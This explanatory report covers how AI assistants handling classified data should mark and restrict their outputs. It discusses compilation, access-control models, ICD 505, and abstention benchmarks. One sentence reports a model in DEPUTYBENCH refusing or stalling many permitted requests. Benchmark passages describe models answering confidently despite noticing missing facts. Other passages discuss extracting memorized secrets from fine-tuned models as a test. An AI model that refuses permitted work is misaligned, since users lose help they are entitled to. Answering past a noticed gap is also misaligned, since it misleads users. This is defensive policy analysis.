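Suppose the fictional navy follows the US rules, and a clerk asks the supply assistant what Boat 7 is receiving this week. The assistant finds the food order, the chemical order and the crane booking, and describes each in one sentence. The marking then proceeds as follows:

1. The assistant lists the three records as sources, because the rules require a list when a document draws on more than one.
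2. It marks each sentence Secret, the level of the record behind it.
3. Under the highest-label principle, it gives the whole answer the provisional label (Secret, { }).
4. It checks the navy's classification guide. Suppose the guide says that these three kinds of record, for one submarine in one week, are together Top Secret and belong to PATROL until the boat returns.
5. It changes the overall label to (Top Secret, {PATROL}), leaves the three sentences marked Secret, and adds an explanation that the records together indicate when the boat will sail.

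The explanation lets someone who later copies only the crane booking into another document see that the booking alone is still Secret. If the explanation isn't clear enough, the DoD information security manual tells that person to ask whoever wrote the original document.

If the assistant also wrote "Boat 7 will probably sail this week", that sentence would state the protected fact and would be Top Secret by itself. Deleting it wouldn't lower the answer to Secret, because the three records would still be together.

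The process is slower if the guide has no entry for this combination. The manual forbids classifying from memory or by "general rules" about broad classes of information, so the clerk can't decide that anything about submarines is Top Secret. The clerk can give the answer a tentative label and send it to an original classification authority. Until that official decides, nobody may use the tentative label to classify another document.

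Even a correct label comes too late in this example. The assistant is approved only for Secret data, so the answer is a spill as soon as it exists, and the clerk may already have read it. The three source records are still Secret, so another clerk could ask the same question. To prevent the leak, the retrieval software has to recognize the combination before it adds the third record to the assistant's context.

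### More combinations than officials can review

A library of n documents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. For 200 documents, that comes to

200 × 199 ÷ 2 = 19,900 pairs, and

200 × 199 × 198 ÷ 6 = 1,313,400 triples.

An official who spent one minute on each pair would need about eight working weeks. The triples would take about 11 years. One more document would add 200 pairs and 19,900 triples.

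The Canisius University post compares language models with older programs that drew inferences from a database. People wrote the rules for those programs, and there were few enough that someone could check they wouldn't produce classified results. A language model has no such list of rules, and the post argues that there aren't enough analysts to check every answer the model gives.

Reviewing the combinations takes somewhat less work than their number suggests, because most reveal nothing and officials can review types of record instead of individual documents. If the 200 documents fall into 12 types, there are only 66 pairs and 220 triples of different types. The guide's entry for Boat 7, for example, covers every food order, chemical order and crane booking. But somebody has to think of a dangerous combination before the guide can cover it, and a model may find one that nobody has considered.

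Sending unforeseen cases to officials could quickly create a backlog. If 200 users each ask 20 questions every working day, and 1% of the answers contain a combination that might need a higher classification, officials would receive 40 cases a day. About 840 cases would arrive in the month (21 working days) before the first decision was due.

An agency can't avoid the backlog by classifying every doubtful combination. Under the executive order, officials must leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it, and must choose the lower level if there is significant doubt about the level. Software that always picks the highest plausible label would do the opposite.

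### Access that depends on past access

One way to stop people from assembling a dangerous combination is to restrict what they may read based on what they have already read. David Brewer and Michael Nash published such a rule in 1989 and called it the Chinese Wall, after the financial industry's term for barriers between departments whose clients have conflicting interests.

Brewer and Nash wrote their rule with business consultants in mind. It sorts files by company and puts competing companies into the same conflict class. A new consultant may choose any bank's files, but after opening Bank A's may not open Bank B's. The consultant may still work for an oil company, because it belongs to a different class. Access therefore narrows as the consultant opens files, whereas under Bell and LaPadula's label rule it stays the same until an official changes someone's label.

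A second rule stops people from writing to one company's files if they can read another company's identifiable information. Without it, a consultant to Bank A could copy the bank's secrets into the oil company's files, where a consultant to both Bank B and the oil company could read them.

The navy could put Boat 7's food orders, chemical orders and crane bookings into one conflict class. A clerk who opened the food order couldn't open the other two records. In the earlier calculation, the clerk's estimate of the chance that the boat is about to sail would stay at 21% instead of rising to 87%. The restriction would also stop a clerk from coordinating the food delivery with the crane.

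In 1990 Catherine Meadows, a computer scientist, extended the Brewer–Nash rule to collections that are more sensitive than their parts. Officials give each combination its own label. If H is the set of files someone has already read and d is the next file, the software allows access only when

label(user) dominates label(H ∪ {d}).

Suppose officials label any two of Boat 7's records (Secret, { }) and all three together (Top Secret, {PATROL}). The clerk can open two records but not the third, while a patrol planner can open all three. The clerk can coordinate the delivery, but the navy has to accept that two records raise the estimate to 57%.

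With a shared AI system, this rule has the same weaknesses as tracking past questions. Clerks can pool what they learn, and a single history for everyone would block innocent requests. If each session had its own history, a clerk could get around the rule by starting a new session. The system therefore has to keep one history per user across sessions, including any notes the assistant saves for later sessions.

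### The mosaic theory in court

US courts have a related idea called the mosaic theory, which holds that the government may withhold a harmless item because an adversary might combine it with others. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), opponents of the Vietnam War sued over the interception of their messages, and the National Security Agency refused to say whether it had intercepted any. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted the refusal, comparing intelligence work in "this age of computer technology" to building a mosaic from thousands of small pieces. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), which let the CIA withhold the names of researchers and institutions that had taken part in its mind-control experiments.

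After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government detained more than a thousand people and refused to release a list of their names. In 2003 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal by two votes to one, accepting that a full list could show terrorists how the investigation was going. Another federal appeals court had been more skeptical in 2002, when it rejected the blanket closure of certain deportation hearings to the public in *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft*, partly because the government could use its mosaic argument to close any hearing.

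David Pozen, now a law professor at Columbia University, developed this criticism in a 2005 article in the Yale Law Journal. A mosaic claim depends on which other pieces an adversary has and how it might fit them together. The government often can't prove such a claim, and the person requesting the information can't disprove it. Since almost any fact could be the missing piece, the theory can justify almost any secrecy. Pozen accepted that adversaries combine scattered facts, but wanted judges to examine the government's claims more closely.

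The compilation rule is less open to this criticism if officials follow it strictly, because they must examine a particular collection and identify the new relationship it reveals. By contrast, officials can make a mosaic claim about a single item while only guessing about the others.

AI makes the government's argument more plausible, but it also makes Pozen's objection more pressing, because a harmless fact might now matter in even more ways. An agency could test some of its claims by giving a capable model the disputed item and the relevant public information. If the model inferred the secret, the agency would have good evidence for withholding the item. If it didn't, the agency could still argue that a later model might.

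The mosaic theory can also work against the government. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), police tracked a suspect's car by GPS for four weeks without a valid warrant. The federal appeals court in Washington cited the theory in ruling that a month of someone's movements reveals much more than any single trip. The Supreme Court upheld the result in 2012 on narrower grounds.

### The Pentagon's automated classification pilot

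The Pentagon is trying to automate some classification work. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that on October 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. The Air Force's top civilian official is to lead the trial, which is to begin within six months. If it succeeds, ACME is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions. On November 24, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported that the department was rolling out the system to manage its growing volume of classified material.

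According to Feinberg's memo, existing procedures cause incorrect classifications that trap useful data in separate systems. An Air Force notice in August said that hundreds of officials classify information with outdated tools, which leads to frequent errors and over-classification, and that the department has a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin, who studies AI at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, told Lawrence that the memo's concerns were justified and that automation could help correct human mistakes. He also said that in many cases, most of the information isn't sensitive enough for a misclassification to be a serious worry.

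A digital reference could also help with compilation. Officials are supposed to check whether someone else has already classified a combination, and software could search all the guides faster than a person. But under the executive order, only the president, the vice president and certain other officials can classify information for the first time, and the DoD information security manual doesn't allow contractors to do so. Under these rules, ACME can recommend a classification or apply an existing guide, but an authorized official has to make any new decision.

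Human checking would be a large job even if officials reviewed only a sample. When contractors recommend documents for declassification, the manual requires government employees to check at least 5% of the total volume. If the department applied the same rule to ACME and the whole backlog, employees would have to check 7 million pages, which would take one person about 117 years at two minutes a page.

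Nobody appears to have published an error rate for ACME, and the Pentagon didn't immediately tell Lawrence which AI models it would use. The best-known public measurement is from 2016, when Renato Rocha Souza, Flavio Coelho, Rohan Shah and Matthew Connelly tested machine-learning programs on nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s. The programs could identify 90% of the classified cables while wrongly flagging less than 11% of the unclassified ones.

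At those rates, in a batch of 1,000 cables, 100 of them classified, the software would miss 10 classified cables and could wrongly flag almost 99 others. Slightly more than half of the flagged cables could then be false alarms. Current models would probably do better. However, the researchers scored the software against officials' original decisions, and found many cables that officials seemed to have classified too highly or not highly enough, so software that always agreed with the officials would repeat their mistakes.

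The experiment also tested each cable separately, so it provides no evidence about compilation. Wallin warned Lawrence that faster declassification could help an adversary piece together sensitive information from separate releases. This could happen even if ACME made the right decision about each page considered alone. To catch it, the system would have to compare each page with everything the government had already released and with the rest of the backlog.

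A complete reference would also be a sensitive compilation. According to the DoD manual on classification guides, even an unclassified guide may need protection because its entries together can point to critical information. The department's central repository currently excludes guides that contain Top Secret, SCI or special access program information. If ACME held every guide in one place, its contents would show which facts the department most wants to hide and which combinations reveal them. Keeping a separate copy for each compartment would reduce that risk, but no copy could be used to check for dangerous combinations across compartments.

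## What does withholding cost?

One drawback of withholding information is that separate copies of ACME would miss dangerous combinations. Emily Harding told German that deciding how much to give an AI assistant is "kind of a Catch-22". Economists measure the loss from not knowing something by the value of information, which is how much better a decision turns out, on average, when the person or system making it has the information.

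### Two routes

Suppose the fictional supply assistant has to choose a sea route for a cargo of spare parts. Route A adds no cost if it is open, but adds $100,000 if a naval exercise has blocked it and the ship has to turn back. Route B always adds $40,000. There is a 30% chance that route A is blocked, and the exercise schedule is Top Secret.

Without the schedule, the expected cost of route A is 0.3 × 100 = 30. That is less than 40, so the assistant chooses route A every time. With the schedule, it chooses route A when it is open and route B when it isn't, at an expected cost of

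0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 40 = 12.

Withholding the schedule therefore costs 30 − 12 = 18 per decision.

Now suppose a leak of the schedule would cause a loss of 10,000. By the earlier rule, b > p × D, sharing is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a leak by less than 18 ÷ 10,000, or 0.18 percentage points, per decision. This threshold depends on how uncertain the assistant is about the route.

| Chance that A is blocked | Cost without the schedule | Cost with it | Cost of withholding | Highest acceptable added leak risk |
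|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.03 points |
| 30% | 30 | 12 | 18 | 0.18 points |
| 40% | 40 | 16 | 24 | 0.24 points |
| 90% | 40 | 36 | 4 | 0.04 points |

The schedule is most valuable at 40%, where the two routes look equally good. It adds little at 5% or 90%, because the assistant would usually choose the right route without it.

The acceptable leak risk is lower when the assistant can use a substitute for the full schedule. Suppose that a patrol planner sends it a one-word warning that is right 90% of the time, whether or not the route is blocked. If the chance of a blocked route is still 30%, following the warning has an expected cost of 16.6, which saves 13.4 of the 18 that the full schedule would save. Sharing the schedule would then save only another 4.6, so the acceptable leak risk falls to about 0.05 percentage points. Without the warning, a schedule that guides 100 separate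 shipments saves 1,800 in total, so a total leak risk of up to 18% would be acceptable.

The calculation leaves out damage that has no price, such as the death of a covert source or the loss of an ally's trust. Officials could assign it a number, but the result would depend almost entirely on the number they chose. An average also treats a small chance of catastrophe as equal to a steady series of minor losses, which a government may reasonably refuse to do.

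The leak risk is hard to measure too. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.18% per decision, testers would need about 1,660 trials in a row without a leak, and the trials would have to resemble real use. Finally, the calculation assumes that somebody already knows which decisions the secret would improve, but nobody knew this in the best-known failure to share intelligence.

### The 9/11 Commission's findings

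The 9/11 Commission objected in its 2004 report that need-to-know assumes "it is possible to know, in advance" who will need a piece of information. Its clearest example concerns two of the hijackers, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi. The CIA had followed Mihdhar to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000 and knew he had a US visa.

On June 11, 2001, FBI and CIA analysts met in New York with FBI agents who were investigating the bombing of the USS *Cole*. One analyst showed the agents photographs from Kuala Lumpur, and they asked why someone had taken them and where the rest were. The analyst had read National Security Agency reports that linked Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility, which the agents would have recognized from an earlier case. But the reports carried a warning against sharing them with criminal investigators without the Justice Department's permission, so the analyst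 didn't mention them.

A CIA analyst at the same meeting knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles, but nobody asked and the analyst didn't volunteer the information. The analyst later told investigators that CIA analysts weren't authorized to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Two days after the meeting, Mihdhar received a new visa, and on July 4 he flew to New York. The FBI didn't start looking for him until late August, as the 9/11 Commission recounts.

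Nobody at that meeting could have calculated the value of sharing, because the agents didn't know what to ask for and the analysts didn't know what the facts would mean to the agents. An AI system that could read all the files might have made the connection without being asked, but one limited to a single agency's files would have had the same gaps in knowledge as that agency's staff.

Access rules were only part of the problem. In March 2000, several people in the CIA's Bin Ladin unit opened a cable reporting that one of the Kuala Lumpur travelers had flown to Los Angeles, but none of them acted on it. The 9/11 Commission concluded that better sharing might have led investigators to Mihdhar, but it did not conclude that sharing would have prevented the attacks.

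The Commission also found that officials could face criminal, civil or internal penalties for sharing too much, but no punishment for sharing too little. In the route example, the office that owns the schedule would take the blame for a leak, while the supply office would bear the extra 18. An official who considers only the schedule office's interests will withhold too much.

The 9/11 Commission proposed that agencies separate each report's facts from its sources when they first write it, so that the facts can go to as many people as possible. Users would search across agencies and ask for further details, while software would control access to each piece of data and record every query. The intelligence agencies later adopted a "responsibility to provide" information, which also appears in their AI directive, ICD 505.

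### The mass leaks of 2010 and 2023

Wide sharing has also done harm. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military reports and about 250,000 State Department cables. The State Department had made its cables available on SIPRNet as part of the push after September 11 to share information. Manning's job was to assess threats around Baghdad, which didn't require cables from embassies worldwide.

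Ecuador expelled the US ambassador over one of the leaked cables, and the US ambassador to Mexico resigned. The general who had led the Pentagon's review of the damage testified in 2013 that it had found no specific killing that resulted from the leak. The State Department responded to the leak by cutting SIPRNet off from its cable database, so people who needed the cables lost access to them.

In 2023 Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, was arrested for posting classified documents in an online chat group, many of them about the war in Ukraine. He maintained computer networks and had a Top Secret clearance with SCI access for that work. His supervisors had noticed him reading intelligence unrelated to his job and had warned him, but they left his access in place.

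Both leakers had valid clearances, so a clearance check wouldn't have stopped them, but a check on whether each document was relevant to their work might have. The 9/11 Commission had asked for wide searches together with controls on each piece of data. In both cases the government had provided the wide access without effective controls, so the leaks don't refute the Commission's proposal.

An AI system makes both halves more important. Someone in Manning's position today wouldn't have to copy 250,000 cables. An assistant could pick out the hundred most damaging and summarize them on one page, which a limit on bulk downloads wouldn't catch.

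### Conflicts and workarounds

Organizations that hide their plans from each other can get in each other's way. In February 2009 the British submarine HMS *Vanguard* and the French *Le Triomphant*, both built to carry nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic. The two navies didn't tell each other where these submarines patrolled. Nobody was hurt, but both boats needed repairs.

AI systems in separate enclaves could cause similar conflicts more often, because they can make many plans quickly. One might send a supply ship through waters that another has reserved for a live-fire exercise. A separate service with access to both plans could reply "choose another area" without giving a reason, subject to the limits on repeated questions.

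Restrictions can also push people out of the protected system. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, found that dissatisfied users were "electing to avoid entering the system entirely", as quoted in Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004). The military treated video from Predator drones in Iraq as unclassified and protected it with improvised rules. Officials also labeled documents below their proper classification to make them easier to carry between meetings.

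An approved assistant that lacks the files its users need gives them a similar reason to go elsewhere. A clerk might retype a list of late parts into a public chatbot at home, where the navy has no access controls and no log. In 2023 Samsung engineers pasted the company's internal code into ChatGPT to look for errors, and Samsung responded by banning such tools. There is no public count of how often people with clearances put work material into public chatbots. Any such leaks count against withholding, because they reduce the protection it is supposed to provide.

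### Confident answers from incomplete files

An assistant may not notice that it lacks information. Suppose route A has a 60% chance of being blocked. An assistant that knows this chooses route B, at a cost of 40. An assistant that searches its files, finds no notice of an exercise and concludes that route A is open chooses route A, at an expected cost of 60. With the schedule, the expected cost would be 24, so the mistake raises the cost of withholding from 16 to 36.

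Researchers test for this mistake by asking questions that have no supportable answer and counting how often a model abstains, either by declining to give a definite answer or by pointing out the problem. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that called for abstention. Some of these were math and science problems with everything before the final question deleted. GPT-4o abstained on an average of 69% of the questions where it should have, and OpenAI's o1 on 66%.

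Training models to reason at length made them more accurate but worse at abstaining. The table compares two ordinary models to versions of them trained this way.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention when appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| The same model with reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| The same model with reasoning training (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |

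The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning traces but still gave a definite answer. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. The leading models they tested abstained on only 19% to 41% of questions that lacked a necessary fact. Further training on such questions raised the rate for one open model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, from 21% to 64%. But that model noticed the missing information 78% of the time, so it sometimes answered despite having noticed it.

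Gu and colleagues then trained models to begin by stating whether the question was answerable, and to stop immediately if it wasn't. The training rewarded correct abstentions and penalized models for abstaining on questions they could have answered. Afterward, the models abstained in nearly all cases where they had noticed a gap.

*When Confidence Fails* (2026) found similar results on medical questions. It removed the correct answer from multiple-choice questions that included "insufficient information" as an option. GPT-4o did best, but it chose that option only 38% of the time. The open models did much worse.

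Telling a model to abstain when it lacks evidence can help a great deal. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a test of 100 questions for which three older OpenAI models had no supporting evidence. None abstained by default. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstained every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on 62 questions. A separate software gate raised the abstention rate to 98–100% for all three. But every question called for abstention, so a system that refused everything would have scored 100%.

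Most of the models named in these tests are one to three generations old, and current ones may well do better. They can also withhold too much. In the DEPUTYBENCH tests, GPT 6.2 Astra refused or put off many permitted requests. Access controls can make a system less useful even when it doesn't refuse. For example, models trained on a single access level scored lower.

These tests probably understate the problem for classified work. A question that lacks a necessary number often looks incomplete, but a filtered set of files may look complete. In the earlier warship example, an assistant that answers "eleven" has two sources that agree, and nothing in its context suggests that a hidden satellite report counted twelve. Better training in abstention wouldn't help, because the available files appear to answer the question.

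### Admitting a gap without describing it

The filtering software could add a warning when it removes the satellite report, but a warning that appears only when something is missing would reveal that the report exists. Like a refusal, the warning can't depend on the secret, so it has to appear on every answer.

A standing notice is more useful if it describes what the system searched, for example "Secret supply files, no compartments, updated this morning". The wording depends only on the labels of the user and the system, so it stays the same whether or not a hidden file exists. But people soon stop reading a notice that never changes. Operators could use stronger wording only for certain subjects. For example, the system could always tell clerks who ask about a sea route to check with the patrol planners.

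The assistant can also name a fact that it needed and didn't find. In the route example, it could reply that the choice depends on whether route A is open, which it can't tell from its files. It can work this out from the question and its files, so the reply reveals nothing about the secret schedule. This is more helpful than a general warning because the clerk learns what to ask. Naming a missing fact wouldn't have helped with the warships, where the assistant had no reason to think anything was missing.

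Someone with wider access can then check the plan. If the clerk sends every shipment to a patrol planner for approval, the planner can change route A to route B without explaining why. A clerk who saw many changes could still reconstruct part of the exercise schedule. To prevent this, the planner would have to send some ships by route B when route A was open, at a cost of 40 each time.

The existence of many classified files isn't secret, so the system can list these files for users who aren't allowed to open them and name the office to ask. The 9/11 Commission favored this kind of openness because experts can't ask for details unless something alerts them to the subject. Officials exempt some files from discovery, and these can't appear on the list, so the system should always add that the list may be incomplete.

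### Putting a price on access

Most access rules either grant or deny access, but JASON's 2004 report proposed a system that would let the government adjust how much risk it accepted. Officials would first decide how many secrets the country could tolerate losing in a year, then share information until the expected losses reached that limit. The aim, as quoted in Secrecy News, was "to maximize information flow" within the acceptable risk. A limit of zero would stop all operations, because every operation involves some risk.

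The risk of sharing a document depends on the form of access as well as the document itself. According to The Washington Times (2004), JASON distinguished "soft access", such as viewing a document once on a secure screen, from the riskier "hard access" of a paper copy. JASON proposed measuring these risks in tokens. One token would cover the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance view one document on screen for one day. Employees would get a supply of tokens, perhaps every year, and would have to ask a manager for more.

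Suppose an analyst like Manning had received 5,000 tokens a year. Viewing 250,000 cables would have used at least 250,000 tokens, and copying them would have used more. The analyst would have run out after at most 2% of the cables. The budget would do less to stop a spy who wanted a single document.

Three years later, researchers from IBM and the Defense Department turned the idea into a mathematical model. *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007) defined the risk of each access as the probability of damage multiplied by its value. It replaced the single line between permitted and forbidden access with a soft boundary and a hard one. Software allows any request below the soft boundary and refuses any above the hard one. In between, it allows the request but takes precautions, such as closer auditing, and charges the user for the risk above the soft boundary.

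Suppose the soft boundary is 2, the hard boundary is 50, and giving a planner the exercise schedule carries a 0.1% chance of a leak that would cause a loss of 10,000. The risk is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, so the software allows access and charges 8. If the chance of a blocked route is 30%, the schedule saves 18, which is more than the risk. If the chance is 5%, the schedule saves 3, and the planner would do better to keep the credit for another decision.

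Each user would have a line of risk credit, like the limit on a credit card. Managers would compare each person's results with the risk that person had used, and could raise or lower the credit. Cheng and colleagues also suggested a market where users could trade units of risk, with the total supply capped. The cap's weakness is that access below the soft boundary uses no credit. Under Fuzzy MLS, a user whose clearance made each cable a low risk might have read all 250,000 without using any credit, unless the risk estimate also took the volume into account.

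The probabilities are also hard to estimate. Cheng and colleagues could rank some requests as riskier than others, but they acknowledged that turning the ranking into probabilities involved guesswork. They replied that every access rule is already a guess about the future, and that their model at least makes the guess explicit. If officials can't put a value on the damage from revealing something, such as a source's name, they can place it above the hard boundary and refuse access outright.

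There is no public evidence that a government put Fuzzy MLS or JASON's tokens into operation, although IBM built a prototype of Fuzzy MLS for System S, an experimental data-analysis system. Executive Order 13526, issued five years after JASON's report, kept the traditional access rules. Secrecy News had pointed out that JASON didn't examine the bureaucratic interests that the existing system served or the obstacles to replacing it.

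Later researchers also identified practical problems. Budgets give people one more thing to manage, somebody has to set a price for every task, and users may spend leftover credit before it expires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) argues that AI agents remove some of these obstacles, because an agent can consider a price before every action without getting tired. But the threat of an audit doesn't deter an agent, so software outside the model has to enforce the budget.

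In their proposal, an agent starts with little access and rents more for a limited time. The price rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. If φ is the share of the combination that the agent already has, the price is multiplied by

1 ÷ (1 − φ).

Suppose an agent may have at most two of three things: text from outsiders, sensitive data and a way to send messages out. With one, the price multiplier is 1.5. With two, it is 3, and the software always refuses the third. Giving up access to the sensitive data doesn't lower the multiplier during the same session, because the data may still be in the agent's context.

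Parkinson and colleagues present this as a research agenda and haven't shown how well it works. Their prices reflect what an agent could change and, by design, don't measure how secret a document is. Reading a patrol schedule would have the same basic price as reading a potato order, because both count as reading. An agency would have to add its own estimate of the damage from a leak, the number officials find hardest to supply.

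## What do current United States rules require?

Section D.7 of Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires intelligence agencies to decide whether each AI system could reveal the classified data it has processed. That decision determines how staff mark everything the system writes. Current US rules don't require officials to quantify the harm a leak could do. Avril Haines signed the directive on January 17, 2025, three days before leaving office as director of national intelligence. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published an equivalent, and a June 2026 presidential memorandum has removed some of the policies that other parts of the directive relied on.

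The directive covers AI that the intelligence agencies develop, buy or use. For agencies that also belong to the Pentagon, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), it doesn't cover AI systems that the Pentagon supplies, as long as they aren't on an intelligence network or used for intelligence. The directive therefore doesn't apply when a DIA accountant drafts a budget memo on GenAI.mil, but it does apply when a DIA analyst uses the same platform to assess a foreign army. It also doesn't cover the fictional navy's supply assistant, so the analyst who covers Iraq better illustrates this rule.

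### The "reasonable potential" test

Section D.7 works as follows:

1. An original classification authority decides how to classify the AI system, its contents, its outputs and its processes, and may record the decisions in a classification guide. These decisions have to take classification by compilation into account.
2. The agency's chief AI officer determines whether the system has the "reasonable potential to reveal or recreate" classified data to which an authorized person has exposed it.
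3. If it does, staff give its outputs the highest classification level and the most restrictive control markings of all the data to which the system has been exposed. They may mark a particular output differently if established classification guidance supports that.
4. If it doesn't, staff mark its outputs like comparable work that people produced without AI.
5. In either case, the system has to run on equipment approved for the data it handles, the data it could reveal, and any capabilities that the system itself reveals.

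The default marking for a system that could reveal its data is stricter than the highest-label principle, because it also counts data unrelated to the question.

The hosting rule also covers secrets that a model's existence reveals. If a model recognizes a new type of foreign missile in satellite images, its existence shows that the agency can identify the missile. The model therefore has to run on a network approved for that information, even if it cannot reproduce any classified pictures.

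The test concerns only data the system has been exposed to, so it doesn't cover facts the system could deduce. If a model has read only Secret reports but combines them to deduce a Top Secret fact, the default marking for its answer is still Secret, even if the agency finds that the model could reveal its data. Only classification by compilation can raise the label, so the original classification authority's guide is important.

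ODNI requires the chief AI officer for all the intelligence agencies to develop guidelines for applying the "reasonable potential" test. Those guidelines don't appear to be public, and the directive contains no threshold. In the FlexOlmo experiment, researchers recovered less than 1% of the documents they sampled from an expert's training data. Whether that meets the test might depend on the size of the collection, because a model that reproduces 0.5% of 100,000 reports reveals 500 of them.

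An agency can test this by trying to extract secrets from its own model. The directive allows staff to use malicious techniques against an agency's AI only with advance approval from the agency's chief AI officer, so the official who makes the decision also controls the most informative test. If two agencies reach different conclusions about the same model, the chief AI officer for all the agencies is supposed to resolve the conflict, in consultation with the office that oversees controlled access programs.

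If an agency wrongly finds that a model can't reveal its data, secrets may go out in documents with markings that are too low. The opposite mistake will lead staff to over-classify routine answers, so fewer colleagues will be able to use them.

### A fine-tuned model and a retrieval system

Suppose an agency fine-tunes a model on Secret port reports, TOP SECRET//SI intercepts and TOP SECRET//TK satellite reports. All three change the same weights. Researchers have extracted memorized text from many models, so the agency would struggle to defend a finding that this one has no reasonable potential to reveal its training data. By default, every answer is then TOP SECRET//SI/TK. The Iraq analyst, who has SI but not TK, can't read any of them, even one that gives only the length of a pier from a Secret port report.

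A reviewer with access to both compartments could mark the answer Secret if the agency's guide classifies pier lengths at that level. If 200 analysts each asked 20 questions a day and each review took one minute, the reviews would take about 67 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than eight people. The model would have to stay on a network approved for TOP SECRET//SI/TK, so someone would also have to transfer each answer to the analyst's network.

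The directive is harder to apply to a retrieval system because it doesn't define "exposed" or distinguish between training data and documents in a model's context. Read literally, "exposed" covers every document the system has ever retrieved for anyone, so after a few weeks of use, every answer would need nearly every marking used in the library.

A narrower reading is more plausible. The directive's stated concern is that data can change or influence an AI system. A document in the context doesn't change the weights, and the model can't repeat it once the software has erased the session. An agency could reasonably count exposure separately for each session, provided that no notes or stored answers carry information into the next one. The public text doesn't settle the point, so an agency that takes this view should record its reasons.

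The table applies the narrower reading. In the retrieval cases, the filter has kept the satellite report out of the session.

| System and answer | Marking if the system could reveal its data | Marking if it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on all three kinds of report; answer uses one port report | TOP SECRET//SI/TK | SECRET |
| Retrieves a port report and an intercept; answer uses both | TOP SECRET//SI | TOP SECRET//SI |
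| Retrieves both; answer uses only the port report | TOP SECRET//SI | SECRET |
| Also loads an old note based on a satellite report; answer uses only the port report | TOP SECRET//SI/TK | SECRET |

The right-hand column is mostly hypothetical, because a model can repeat a document in its context. It also requires someone to know which documents shaped the answer. If the intercept changed the model's wording or choice of figures, a reviewer who sees only a citation to the port report might give the answer too low a classification marking.

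Separate adapters could reduce over-marking, depending on what the agency counts as one AI system. The base model with its SI adapter, counted as its own system, has never been exposed to satellite reports. But if the agency counts the whole service as one system, every answer needs the markings of every adapter. ODNI requires agencies to list each model in a common registry but doesn't specify how to count adapters.

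### Handling rules and the responsibility to provide

Besides a classification label, some reports carry handling rules, such as originator control, that further limit what staff may do with them. The directive requires agencies to design AI that complies with these rules and, "as appropriate and feasible", carries them forward to its outputs. Agencies must also keep inputs and outputs traceable as far as practicable.

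A retrieval system can do this fairly well by listing its sources, copying their handling rules onto the answer and stopping users from forwarding it without the originator's consent. A fine-tuned model usually can't identify which reports influenced a sentence. The directive's qualifications give agencies some leeway, but they don't make clear whether an agency may train on data whose handling rules it can't carry forward.

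The rules don't generally forbid training on classified data. Agencies may train their AI on synthetic data, or on data they obtained and use in accordance with law and policy. Training on a report after its originator has refused permission would presumably violate that condition. The directive also calls for minimum standards for documenting training data, which would help an agency show what it had used.

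The responsibility to provide covers both the data that agencies give an AI system and who may see the system's outputs. Here, the responsibility is meant to help analysts meet professional standards, which include using all available sources and identifying them. A system that misses the satellite report and counts eleven warships instead of twelve makes those standards harder to meet. An official who wants to keep data from an agency's AI therefore can't rely on a general preference for secrecy, though the usual exemptions from discovery still apply.

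Those exemptions can also cover an AI model itself. Thousands of intelligence staff can normally search the common registry, but ODNI allows separate registries for models whose existence is exempt from discovery, such as one built for an unacknowledged program.

### NSPM-11 and the status of ICD 505

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. It directs defense and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, buy models from several suppliers and make the most advanced ones widely available to their staff. It also rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), President Biden's 2024 policy on AI in national security, along with "associated guidance".

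Two former officials, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, assessed the change for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, who had worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, saw more continuity than change in the policy. His main doubt was whether the administration would keep its promises of accountability. Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thought the memorandum treated speed and safeguards as joint requirements. Both focused on who controls AI and how the government may use it, and did not discuss how agencies should classify what AI writes.

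The order most relevant to compartments required intelligence, defense and energy officials to start joint exchanges of AI data and models, "accessible across multiple enclaves", by about October 3. An exchange could keep agencies from building the same tool several times, but it could also undo the separation between enclaves if a model trained on one compartment's data became available in another.

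NSPM-11 limits the exchanges to what "applicable authorities" allow, so it doesn't override classification rules. Under ICD 505's hosting rule, an agency couldn't put a model fine-tuned on SI intercepts into a Secret enclave if the model could reveal those intercepts. The agency could share the original commercial model, an unclassified data set or a testing tool. The memorandum doesn't explain how the exchanges will determine what can be shared.

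ODNI has made at least one technical amendment to ICD 505, to bring it into line with executive orders that Trump issued on January 20, 2025, including one that ended federal diversity programs. The amended text still contains section D.7.

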